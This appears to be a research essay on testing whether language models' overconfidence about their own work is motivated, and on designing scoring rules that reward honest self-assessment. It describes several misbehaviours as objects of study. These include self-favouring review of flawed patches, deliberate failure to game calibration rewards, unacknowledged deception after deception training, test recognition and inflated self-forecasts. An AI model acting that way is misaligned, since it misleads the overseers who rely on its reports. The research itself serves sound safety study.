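A researcher who collected only the 68 would call all 18 excess points overconfidence. Ten of them appear with nothing at stake, so they could come from poor information or habit. Another four are optimism, which affects even a random draw. The last four are the interaction, which appears only when the model stands to gain from a good outcome and has produced the work itself. Motivated overconfidence is the full rise from 60 to 68, including the optimism, but the interaction is the part that theories based on self-image would predict.

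An interaction can also be an artefact of the percentage scale, because multiplying the odds by the same factor changes a probability more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. Comparing the changes in odds checks for this. In this example, the stake multiplies the odds of success by 1.17 for the random draw and by 1.42 for the model's own work. If it had multiplied both by 1.17, the last cell would have been 64 instead of 68, so the interaction is not just an effect of the scale.

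Detecting effects of this size takes a fairly large sample. Suppose researchers ask about each item with and without the stake, and the difference between the two answers has a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 4 points, at the usual 5% significance level, they need

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 20}{4}\right)^2=14^2=196$$

items. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The interaction compares two such differences, so detecting 4 points there takes twice as many, or 392 tasks and 392 draws. With 100 tasks, the number Kaddour and colleagues used, a study could reliably detect a difference of only 5.6 points or more. Asking about the same task many times makes each answer less noisy, but it can't replace a larger set of tasks, because the stake may affect some tasks more than others.

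The main confound is that a stake can carry information about the task or the user. People tend to offer large prizes for difficult work, so a model might lower its estimate when it reads about a prize. It might also infer that the user is anxious and wants reassurance. Telling the model that a coin toss decided whether there would be a stake would weaken both inferences.

Putting the model in a scenario does not give it a stake in the answer. When Cho and Koshiyama changed their scenarios from "a person is considering" to "you are considering", the results for both models they tried shifted by less than two points. The models had nothing to gain in those scenarios, and none of their own work was being judged.

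### Showing the same work under different authors

A second approach keeps the work fixed and changes who seems to have produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Attribution Bias*, where ten models rated computer code, risky actions and other work. In the baseline condition, the work appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's own previous turn, or the model rated it in the same response that produced it.

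Models often rated identical work as more correct and less risky when it appeared to be their own. In one test, a model rated coding patches it had written. When it rated them in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model gave the rating in the same response as the patch. The ratings of faulty patches rose most. Another test used patches that had followed unsafe instructions planted in the code's comments. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared to be the model's own.

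Telling a model that it had written the work had very little effect. The bias was strongest when the model really had written the work and the conversation showed this. If models wanted to protect their reputation, being told they had written the work should have been enough to cause the bias, provided they believed it. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognize their own answers in some way. Two simpler mechanisms could contribute. A model may keep its rating consistent with what it has just written, or it may favor text that it finds predictable, which includes its own text because it generated it.

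Who wrote an answer can also be evidence of its quality. Researchers could measure how strong that evidence is by comparing how often the model's own answers and the other supposed author's answers are right. Any gap in ratings larger than the difference in accuracy justifies would be bias, though the bias could still come from habit rather than motive.

A test for motive has to give the model something to gain from its review. In one condition, the model would gain if its work passed, and in another it would gain if the review found real faults. A habit of favoring its own work should produce the same bias in both conditions, whereas a motivated bias should grow when the model gains from approval and shrink when it gains from finding faults. Khullar and colleagues did not vary what their models could gain, so their results show that the bias exists but not whether it is motivated.

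### Training copies with opposite rewards

The best evidence about cause would come from changing the reward itself. Researchers would start from one saved copy of a model and train further copies on the same tasks, with the reward

$$r=\text{correct}+b\,c$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $b$ is the reward slope. Some copies would train with $b=+0.2$, some with $b=0$ and some with $b=-0.2$. The extra term does not depend on the answer, so every copy still earns most by answering correctly. Afterwards all the copies would estimate their success on new tasks, with no mention of reward.

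The experiment needs the zero-slope copies because training on correctness alone can raise stated confidence, as Damani and colleagues found. Those copies would show how much confidence rises as a side effect of training, and the difference between them and the positive-slope copies would measure the effect of rewarding confidence. All the copies would have the same tasks and information, so poor information could explain a consistent difference only if the slope also changed how well they learned. Measuring each copy's accuracy would show whether it did.

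Many models already state about 95% confidence before such training, so a positive slope could hardly raise it. Researchers could first train the shared starting copy to use the whole confidence scale, or rely mainly on the comparison between zero and negative slopes. They would also need several training runs for each slope. With only one run per slope, asking each of the three copies ten thousand questions would measure those copies very precisely, but chance differences between the runs could still explain the result.

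The experiment gives stronger evidence of cause than the other four because the researchers assign the reward at random, and the reward changes the model whether or not the model believes anything about a stake. It would also detect a belief that training had permanently raised, which tests on the finished model would miss. But it would show only that a reward slope can cause overconfidence. To show that this happened in a commercial model, researchers would also have to measure the reward slope of the graders used to train that model.

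No published experiment appears to have compared positive, zero and negative slopes in this way and then tested the copies' self-assessments on new tasks. Leng and colleagues' corrected reward model comes close because it lowered estimated confidence by about seven points, but it changed the grader's scoring of right and wrong answers together.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, provide the nearest systematic comparison. They trained copies of three small models with eight different rewards. One paid for correctness alone, and the other seven also paid for accurate confidence. All seven were proper scoring rules, but they differed in how they punished mistakes in each direction. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the penalties in lost average reward work out as follows:

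| Reward | Stating 70% | Stating 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Brier-1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |

In nearly every comparison, models were more overconfident when the reward was more lenient toward overconfidence. The copies trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident. The exception was Qwen3 4B on a set of mathematics problems, where many responses had an unusable format.

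This is good evidence that the shape of the reward affects the confidence a model states. But none of the rewards favored stating more than the true chance of success. Models are usually overconfident before such training begins, so a lenient reward may only have corrected their overconfidence more slowly. So the result doesn't show that reward can make a well-calibrated model overconfident, which the positive-slope copies would test.

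### What transfer would add

If a positive slope raised confidence only on the kind of question used in training, the model might have learned just to write "95%" after such questions. A rise on unrelated tasks would suggest a more general change. Researchers could train the model on trivia and test it on computer code, then ask it to state its confidence in words or estimate how many of ten tasks it will solve. If a copy trained only on percentages also reported incomplete work as finished, that would show that the effect had spread beyond the stated number.

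Training on self-assessment generalizes to some extent. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models nine kinds of question about their own behavior, including how likely they were to answer correctly and whether a change in the prompt would alter their answer. In one example, a misleading sentence changed GPT-5.5's answer to an arithmetic problem from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, but the model predicted its answer would stay the same. Reinforcement learning improved such predictions in three families of open models, which also improved somewhat on kinds of question left out of training.

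Their tests of transfer between models suggest that the models may have improved by learning general facts about how language models behave, rather than through special access to their own workings. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a larger gain on questions from the same sources as the training data, where the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of that gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the untrained models wrote theirs while a probe supplied it for the trained ones. Given both results, transfer to new tasks in the slope experiment would show that the effect was broad, but not what the model had learned.

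Testing whether the overconfidence carries over to decisions would be more informative. If a copy states higher numbers but still declines the same bets, it has probably just learned to report differently. If it also accepts losing bets, stops checking its work sooner and asks for help less often, then something that guides its behavior has changed. This would matter most to users, who can correct for an inflated number but not for checks the agent never made.

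### Giving good and bad news of equal strength

Motivated beliefs may also show up in how a model responds to feedback. Researchers would ask a model to estimate its chance of success, then show it the verdict of a checking program that is right three times in four, whether the work is good or bad. If the model starts at 60%, then by Bayes' rule its estimate should rise to 82% after a positive verdict and fall to 33% after a negative one.

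With a model, unlike a person, researchers can save the conversation, then give one copy the good news and an identical copy the bad news. Both copies start from the same estimate and the same evidence, so differences between individuals cannot affect the comparison.

*Belief Bias Identification* (2024), a paper on human beliefs, weights good news by $\alpha$ and bad news by $\beta$. An unbiased learner has $\alpha=\beta=1$, and $\alpha>\beta$ means that good news counts for more. If a learner gave good news full weight and bad news half weight, their belief would still rise from 60% to 82% after good news, but would fall only to 46% after bad news.

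A model can learn unevenly from good and bad outcomes without having a motive. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found that language models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones, but only when the prompt implied that the model was making the choices. For options the model had not chosen, it learned more from the worse-than-expected outcomes. Simulated agents trained to perform well on the same tasks developed the same asymmetry. It was a rational way to learn in those tasks, so it can't count as evidence of wishful thinking.

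Models can also react more to bad news than to good when nobody's interests are involved. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gave models matched evidence that a patient was getting better or worse. With strong evidence, their risk estimates moved 19.7 percentage points further on bad news than on good. Even after adjustment for limited room on the scale, the models reacted more to worsening evidence in 67% of comparisons and less in 27%. They may have learned from medical writing that warnings deserve attention. They may also have learned that a failed software test is more informative than a passed one, which would hide a bias toward good news about their own code.

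A habit of writing a usual number could also be mistaken for motivated overconfidence. If a model normally writes 85% and drifts back toward it after any news, it would appear to ignore bad news and accept good news, even if it had no preference between them.

The experiment therefore needs a comparison with news about someone else's work, using the same checking program and the same starting estimates. General caution and a habit of giving a particular number should affect the model's response to both kinds of news equally, while a motive should have more effect when the news is about the model's own work. Giving the model a stake in the news would strengthen the test further, because Thaler found that people do not distort news merely because it is pleasant.

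### Comparing numbers, bets and activations

The remaining comparison is between a model's stated confidence, its behavior and its internal state. For each piece of finished work, researchers would record the probability the model states, the bets it accepts and declines at different odds, and a probe's reading of its internal state. They would repeat these measurements when a high estimate earns more reward and when it earns less. A gap between the stated probability and the other two measures could come from habit, but a strategic gap should appear only when a high estimate earns more reward.

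*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* shows that the gap between a model's internal and stated confidence can be large without any evident motive. This 2026 study tested Qwen2-VL on images damaged in various ways. The model's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROC values from 0.82 to 0.99. But its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, including one where it was right only 22% of the time. A trained habit of stating high confidence would produce nearly constant numbers like these.

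Bets are useful only if the model can bet sensibly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* describes models that kept answering whatever the penalty for mistakes, even when told to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. On very hard questions with penalties of at least 10, GPT-5-mini scored −0.54 on average, on a scale adjusted for the penalty. It would have scored −0.09 if a program had used its stated confidence to decide when to abstain, so that confidence contained useful information that the model did not act on. Before an experiment, researchers should test models on bets with known odds, such as coin tosses, and exclude those that fail.

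The words already in a conversation can also influence a model's bet. In *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning, then let the model choose between solving a problem alone and using a tool. The sentence changed many decisions, but the changes had little to do with whether the model could solve the problem. When the researchers cut the reasoning at the same place but added no sentence, the decisions barely changed. A model that has just written "90%" might accept a bet because it wrote that number, so researchers should collect the estimate and the bet in separate copies of the conversation.

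Even with this precaution, the experiment could not distinguish a raised belief from a greater readiness to commit to an answer, since either could raise both the number and the bets. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that confidence expressed in words predicted commitment better than correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC across four models that answered without extended reasoning. In Gemma 4, altering activations associated with stated confidence changed the model's later decisions. The token probabilities of a model's answers would help because they were more closely related to correctness.

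A probe trained on a model's activations detects whatever pattern helps it predict its training labels, and that pattern may not be the model's belief. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate answers in chains of arithmetic. Their probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.98 in all five model settings) but were close to chance at predicting whether an error would make the final answer wrong. Likewise, a probe that detects problems in an agent's work may not measure whether the agent expects to succeed.

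For the same reason, researchers should train a success probe on tasks with no stake and test it on new tasks before introducing a stake. They should also add the stake to random draws to see whether just mentioning the stake changes the probe's reading.

Training may also make it harder to distinguish what a model reports from what it believes. *Evolving Deception* (2026) compared agents' descriptions of their own conduct with an auditor's. Under neutral or honesty-guided conditions, agents acknowledged all their deceptions. After being optimized for deception, agents based on Gemini acknowledged 67% and those based on Qwen 70%. The paper interprets this as rationalization, but the agents may have known about the other deceptions and denied them. Asking a model whether it deceived someone produces another report, which may also differ from what the model believes.

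### Probes for motivated reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, have come closest to detecting motivated reasoning inside a model. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favored one option. The hint might be an expert's opinion, an option presented as the model's own earlier answer, or a label in the question's formatting. If the model switched to the hinted option, they classed its reasoning as motivated. They excluded responses that mentioned the hint, then trained probes to predict this classification from the model's activations.

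Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes distinguished motivated cases from all others with an average AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the model, type of question and hint. After the reasoning was complete, they outperformed GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole text, at telling whether a model had followed the hint or would have chosen the same answer anyway. An influence can therefore be detectable in the activations even when it is hidden in the written reasoning.

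The models gained nothing by following the hints, however, and changing an answer after hearing an expert's opinion can be reasonable. The definition covers any reasoning toward an answer fixed in advance, regardless of what fixed it. To apply the method to self-assessment, researchers would instead label an estimate as motivated if it rose when high estimates were rewarded. They would then test whether a probe could identify such estimates on new tasks and with a new kind of stake.

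In two of the study's models, a probe could identify the hinted option at the end of the reasoning with more than 86% accuracy, and accuracy stayed high even when the model had not followed the hint. A probe might similarly detect that a prompt had mentioned a reward even if the reward had no effect on the estimate, so detection alone would not show that the overconfidence was motivated.

### Whether the stake is real

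A model cannot spend money, so offering it a dollar in a prompt may give it no incentive. If its estimates stay the same, that could be because it has no motivated bias or because the offer didn't motivate it.

Attempts to reproduce human experiments have this weakness. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved toward their party's position on an energy law. The researchers gave the models the same information and instructions, then compared the models' average answers with people's across the conditions of each study. No model showed a strong positive correlation in any study. GPT-4o mini had a moderate correlation of 0.53 in one study and −0.26 in another. Many models declined to answer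 so often that the researchers could not include them in some comparisons.

The models had no assigned party, so they had little stake in defending one when instructed to. The study is useful evidence that prompts that motivate people don't reliably have the same effect on models. It is weak evidence about self-assessment, because none of the questions concerned the models' own performance.

Rewards from training are more plausible stakes because they have shaped the model. But a prompt that states a grader's preference can alert the model that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues show selected transcripts in which models recognized that they were being tested. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. Another model chose the users because it thought graders would reward that choice. A model that recognized a test of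 self-assessment might similarly give modest estimates because it expected modesty to score well, which would hide the motive under study.

Their method of implanting beliefs through invented documents would reduce this problem, and combining it with the slope experiment would separate habit from motive. Researchers would first train copies of the model with a positive slope. They would then train some copies on documents in which graders now reward modest estimates, and others on documents in which graders still reward high ones. Finally, all the copies would assess their work on ordinary tasks. If the two groups gave the same estimates, the high estimates would be a habit left by the earlier reward. If the first group gave lower estimates, the copies would be responding to the reward they expected.

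The researchers should compare the two groups with each other, not with the original model. In their promise-keeping experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that both sets of documents made the early copy of o3 break fewer promises. They suspect that training on so many documents about honesty made the model more honest in general. Documents about modest estimates could likewise lower confidence, whichever grader preference they described.

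### How the question is asked

A model can express very different levels of confidence depending on how it is asked. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it had to choose a number. An experiment that asked only for numbers would find severe overconfidence and leave little room for a stake to increase it.

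The size of a bias can also depend on how confidence is measured. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer as either their own or a user's, the average gap in confidence was 16 points when measured by the token probability of "true", 18 when the models gave a percentage and 27 when they gave a phrase such as "very high". The gap had the same direction for all six models in all three formats, so the existence of the bias is better supported than any one estimate of its size.

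Even small changes to a prompt matter when the expected effect is only 4 points. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared asking models for several estimates with asking for the same estimates and a weight for each. Asking for weights increased three measures of error by between 2.1 and 3.9 percentage points. Using the weights to average the estimates changed those errors by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all of the increase came from asking for the weights.

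Researchers should therefore use identical wording in the conditions they compare and change only the stake. They should also repeat the experiment in at least two formats, chosen before they see the results. A motivated effect should have the same direction in every format, though its size may vary. If a stake raised the model's percentages but left its verbal ratings and bets unchanged, the most likely explanation would be that the model had learned to write higher numbers.

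## Which scoring rules would make honest self-assessment pay?

A developer can use proper scoring rules to reward a model for honest estimates. Glenn Brier proposed one such rule, the Brier score, for weather forecasts in 1950, and proper scoring rules have since become the standard way to reward probability estimates. They are harder to apply to a model's self-assessment because another part of the reward may favor confidence, and because the model also does the work it is forecasting, so it can change the outcome.

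### Why honest reports earn the most

Suppose a model will succeed with probability $p$ and states a confidence of $c$. The outcome $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the developer pays the model minus its Brier score, $-(c-y)^2$. Its average payment is

$$-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2=-(c-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$. The term before it is zero when $c=p$ and negative otherwise, so the model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of success. If that chance is 40%, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 40% and 0.40 for stating 80%.

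The logarithmic rule pays $\ln c$ after a success and $\ln(1-c)$ after a failure. The average payment changes with the report at the rate

$$\frac{p}{c}-\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

which is positive below $p$, zero at $p$ and negative above it, so this rule is proper too. It punishes false certainty much more severely. A failure after stating 99% costs 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. After stating 100%, it costs 1 under the Brier score, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

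There are many other proper rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy described the whole family in 1956 for events with a finite number of outcomes, Leonard Savage used such rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery gave a complete description in 2007. For two outcomes, the result has a simple geometric form. Take any convex curve $G$, meaning one that bends upward, and draw its tangent at the stated confidence $c$. The forecaster's average payment is the height of that tangent at the true probability $p$:

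$$S(c,p)=G(c)+G'(c)(p-c)$$

A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no report can have a higher expected score than the honest report's, $G(p)$. Every proper rule comes from such a curve. For the Brier score, the curve is $G(p)=-p(1-p)$.

### When the grader also likes confidence

Many of the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested gave higher rewards to answers with higher confidence scores. Suppose that such a grader adds $s\cdot c$ to the reward, so that $s$ is its reward slope, and that the developer tries to correct this with a Brier penalty of weight $\lambda$. The total is $s\,c-\lambda(c-y)^2$, and its average is

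$$s\,c-\lambda(c-p)^2-\lambda p(1-p)$$

This changes with the report at the rate $s-2\lambda(c-p)$. Setting the rate to zero gives the most profitable report:

$$c^*=p+\frac{s}{2\lambda}\quad\text{(up to a limit of 1)}$$

With a 40% chance of success, $s=0.2$ and $\lambda=1$, the model should state 50%. It should add ten points to every estimate, capped at 100%, so all tasks with a 90% chance or better get 100%. For tasks below a 90% chance, the estimates still rank tasks correctly, and a user who knew $s$ and $\lambda$ could subtract the excess.

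Doubling $\lambda$ halves the bias, but no finite $\lambda$ removes it. Inflating the report by ten points adds only $s^2/(4\lambda)=0.01$ to the reward, so a model trained on noisy rewards might take a long time to learn to do it.

In this formula, as in Optimal Expectations, the bias is inversely proportional to the reward for accuracy. But here the model's belief is correct and only its report is inflated. In most of the wishful-thinking experiments, people's bias barely changed when they were paid more for accuracy. A model that inflates its reports for reward should inflate them less when accuracy is rewarded more, if it knows about the larger reward or trains with it.

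### Failing on purpose

The obvious remedy is a very large $\lambda$. But a model can also earn a good calibration score by making sure that it fails and stating a low confidence. To see when this pays, let a correct answer earn $A$, so that the full reward is $A\,y+s\,c-\lambda(c-y)^2$. A model that tries its best and makes the most profitable report earns an average of

$$V(p)=(A+s)\,p-\lambda p(1-p)+\frac{s^2}{4\lambda}$$

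If it fails on purpose, its chance of success is zero and it earns $V(0)=s^2/(4\lambda)$. The gain from trying is therefore

$$V(p)-V(0)=p\,\bigl[A+s-\lambda(1-p)\bigr]$$

The bracket is smallest when $p$ is close to zero, so trying pays at every level of ability only if

$$A+s\ge\lambda$$

The formula for $V(p)$ assumes a report below 100%, but the condition also holds at 100%, because the reward for extra ability is always lowest at $p=0$.

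When $A=1$, $s=0$ and $\lambda=2$, a model with a 30% chance of getting a question right earns $0.3-2\times0.21=-0.12$ on average if it tries and honestly states 30%. If it writes "Unknown" and states 0%, it earns 0. Giving up earns more than an honest attempt on every question where the model's chance of success is below 50%. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

A calibration chart would not reveal the problem. As Tan and colleagues point out, a model can mix real attempts with gibberish and report the lower chance of success that results. Suppose it could answer a group of questions correctly 60% of the time. If it writes gibberish half the time, it is right 30% of the time and can truthfully state 30%. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, so the only sign of the problem is its lower accuracy. If the model gives up only on hard questions while it improves on easy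 ones, its overall accuracy may even rise during training, and the developers may miss the problem.

The condition limits how far a developer can reduce the bias by raising $\lambda$ alone. With $A=1$ and $s=0.2$, $\lambda$ can be at most 1.2, which leaves a bias of 8.3 points. Reducing the bias to one point takes $\lambda=10$, and then a correct answer must earn at least 9.8. In general, the smallest bias that keeps best effort worthwhile is

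$$\frac{s}{2(A+s)}$$

The outcome therefore depends on how much the grader rewards confidence relative to correctness. Raising $A$ and $\lambda$ together works because the grader's bonus for confidence then makes up a smaller share of the reward.

### Which rewards resist hacking

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid both problems. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. They call a reward scheme non-hackable if it has three properties:

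- More confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- The model earns most on average by stating its true chance of success.
- An honest model earns more on average when its chance of success is higher.

In the weak version of the definition, ties are allowed. Their theorem says that a scheme with smooth $f$ and $g$ is weakly non-hackable exactly when there is a function $h$ such that

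$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}=h(c)\le 0\quad\text{for } 0<c<1,\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0^+)\ge g(0^+)$$

where $0^+$ means the limit as confidence approaches zero. If $h$ is negative everywhere, the scheme is strictly non-hackable, so honesty is the only best report and extra ability always pays.

When the condition on $h$ holds, an honest report earns the highest average reward, because the average reward changes with the report at the rate $(c-p)h(c)$, which is positive below the true probability and negative above it. The condition at zero ensures that effort is rewarded too. An honest model's average reward rises with its ability at the rate $f(c)-g(c)$, and this gap is narrowest at zero confidence because $f$ rises and $g$ falls. So at zero confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. For a Brier penalty of weight $\lambda$, $f(0)=A-\lambda$ and $g(0)=0$,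 which gives $A\ge\lambda$, the earlier condition with $s=0$.

The theorem also shows that no proper rule can fully correct for a grader's preference for confidence. If that preference adds $s\,c$ to both rewards, it adds $s/(c-1)$ to one side of the equation and $s/c$ to the other, and these are equal only if $s=0$.

The following table uses the reward schemes that Tan and colleagues compare. The number after "Brier" or "Log" is the weight of the calibration term. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

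| Scheme | Right answer | Wrong answer | Wrong at 99% confidence | Failing on purpose beats trying when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 0 | Never |
| Brier score alone | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | −0.98 | 100% |
| Brier-1 | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | −0.98 | Never |
| Brier-2 | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | −1.96 | 50% |
| Logarithmic rule alone | $\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | −4.6 | 100% |
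| Log-1 | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | −4.6 | About 65% |
| Brier-log hybrid | $c$ | $c+\ln(1-c)$ | −3.6 | Never |

A reward for correctness alone passes only the weak test, because its $h$ is zero and an honest report gets the same reward as any other. The hybrid and Brier-1, which Damani and colleagues proposed, both pass the strict test.

A model can maximize the two scores that reward only calibration by giving wrong answers and reporting zero confidence in them, and the models that Tan and colleagues trained on these scores ended up with almost no right answers. The paper describes both scores as non-hackable above a 50% chance of success, because in that range a little more ability earns a little more reward. But under the Brier score, a model that has a 90% chance of success and reports 90% confidence still loses 0.09 on average, while it would lose nothing by giving a wrong answer with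 zero confidence.

Under the logarithmic rule on the full scale, a model can score higher by failing on purpose, however large the fixed bonus for correctness, because the penalty for being right at almost zero confidence has no limit. Tan and colleagues solved this by restricting the scale. They had models state whole numbers from 0 to 100 and converted them to probabilities between 1/202 and 201/202. With a bonus of 1 for a right answer and a logarithmic weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, models no longer gain by failing on purpose. They compare this to the truncated logarithmic scoring that Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill described in 1966.

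### Penalizing overconfidence more than underconfidence

The Brier score charges the same for an estimate 20 points too high as for one 20 points too low. A developer who worries more about overconfidence can choose a proper rule that doesn't. Stating $c$ instead of the true $p$ reduces the average reward by

$$\int_p^c (x-p)\,|h(x)|\,dx$$

so the size of $h$ at each confidence level determines how much errors there cost. For Brier-1, $|h|$ is 2 everywhere. For the hybrid, it is $1/(1-c)$, which grows toward the top of the scale, so overestimates pass through the expensive part. If the true chance of success is 70%, stating 90% under the hybrid costs 0.130 and stating 50% costs 0.047. Under Brier-1, both cost 0.040.

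Other schemes that Tan and colleagues tested tilt the other way. A model that knew its chance of success and optimized perfectly would report the same number under any strictly proper scheme. The tilt matters for a model that is unsure of its chances or has not finished learning, because a tilted scheme penalizes one kind of mistake less than the other.

The tilt also matters when a grader likes confidence. Setting $s+\lambda(c-p)h(c)$ to zero gives the bias under any of these rules:

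$$c-p=\frac{s}{\lambda\,|h(c)|}$$

With $s=0.2$ and $\lambda=1$, the most profitable reports are:

| True chance of success | Brier | Logarithmic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 12% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 92% | 92% |

The hybrid nearly eliminates the inflation at 90%, where a false assurance is most likely to stop someone from checking the work, but it leaves more inflation at 10% than the Brier score does. The logarithmic rule leaves the least bias overall, partly because its penalties are larger at the same $\lambda$, but it is also the most open to deliberate failure.

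### Paying for "I don't know"

Instead of asking for a number, a developer can let the model decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ along with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a chance $p$ of being right earns an average of

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

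by answering. This is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$, so answering pays only above the threshold. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. At 75%, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper gives 2, which is a slip), so a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 on average by answering, while one that is 90% sure gains 0.6.

Some exams have long worked this way, including India's engineering entrance test and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues stress that the instructions must state the threshold, because one model can then behave optimally at every threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model will do better under some hidden penalties and a bold one under others.

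A grader who dislikes refusals would distort this rule much as a preference for confidence distorts the Brier score. If every answer earned an extra 0.2 points, right or wrong, then at a stated threshold of 75% the model would raise its expected score by answering whenever it was more than 70% confident.

A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. To get a number, the developer can ask for a confidence $c$ and score the answer at every threshold at once, counting the model as having answered wherever $t$ is below $c$ and as having abstained elsewhere. If $w(t)$ is the weight given to each threshold, the rewards for right and wrong answers are

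$$f(c)=\int_0^c w(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Each threshold $t$ works like a separate bet, which is worth taking only if the chance of success exceeds $t$. A model that states its true probability accepts exactly the bets worth taking. If its chance is 60% and it states 80%, it also accepts the bets with thresholds between 60% and 80%, which lose on average. If it states 40%, it misses the bets with thresholds between 40% and 60%, which would gain on average. The average over thresholds is therefore a proper rule, and strictly proper if every threshold has some weight.

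Weighting all thresholds $t$ equally produces the hybrid in the table, and weighting each by $2(1-t)$ produces Brier-1. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) obtains Brier-1 from equal weights because it first rescales each bet so that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and abstaining scores $2t-1$. On that scale, putting most of the weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 gives a truncated logarithmic rule.

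Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every weakly non-hackable scheme is an average of this kind plus a fixed reward for each outcome, with the reward for a right answer at least as large as the reward for a wrong one. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means deciding which thresholds matter. A company that ships code without review only when the agent is at least 95% sure should put much of the weight near 95%.

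High stated thresholds cause a practical problem because the penalty becomes so large, reaching 99 points at a threshold of 99%. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) multiply all the rewards at a threshold by $1-t$, which keeps the penalty below 1 without changing when answering is better than abstaining. They also show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can remove the effect of the penalty's size. If half the responses in a group are right and half are wrong, they get advantages of +1 and −1 whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. Only a group that contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserves any information about the penalty's size, and such groups were rare in their training runs. Even a proper scoring rule therefore needs a training algorithm that preserves the differences between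 its rewards. He and colleagues subtract the group's average without dividing, the same change that fixed the exaggerated predictions studied by Bereket and Leskovec.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

All these proofs assume that the chance of success doesn't depend on the estimate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. An agent can break it by failing on purpose, but a forecast can also affect the outcome because other people respond to it. A low estimate may lead a reviewer to repair the patch, and a high one may lead a manager to give the agent more time.

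*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. It counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if the risk looks high. If the AI published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual risk would match it, so any of the three could be honest. The Brier score gives the 10% and 90% forecasts the same average loss, 0.09, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which makes a run much less likely.

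The forecast that scores best is usually not honest. Suppose an agent gets more computing time the more confident it sounds, and its chance of success is $0.42+0.4c$, where $c$ is its stated confidence. The honest report is 70%, since $0.42+0.4\times0.7=0.70$, and its average Brier loss is 0.21. If the agent states 100%, its chance of success rises to 82% and its average loss falls to 0.18. It scores better by overstating its chances by 18 points, even though the rule is strictly proper and no grader favors confidence.

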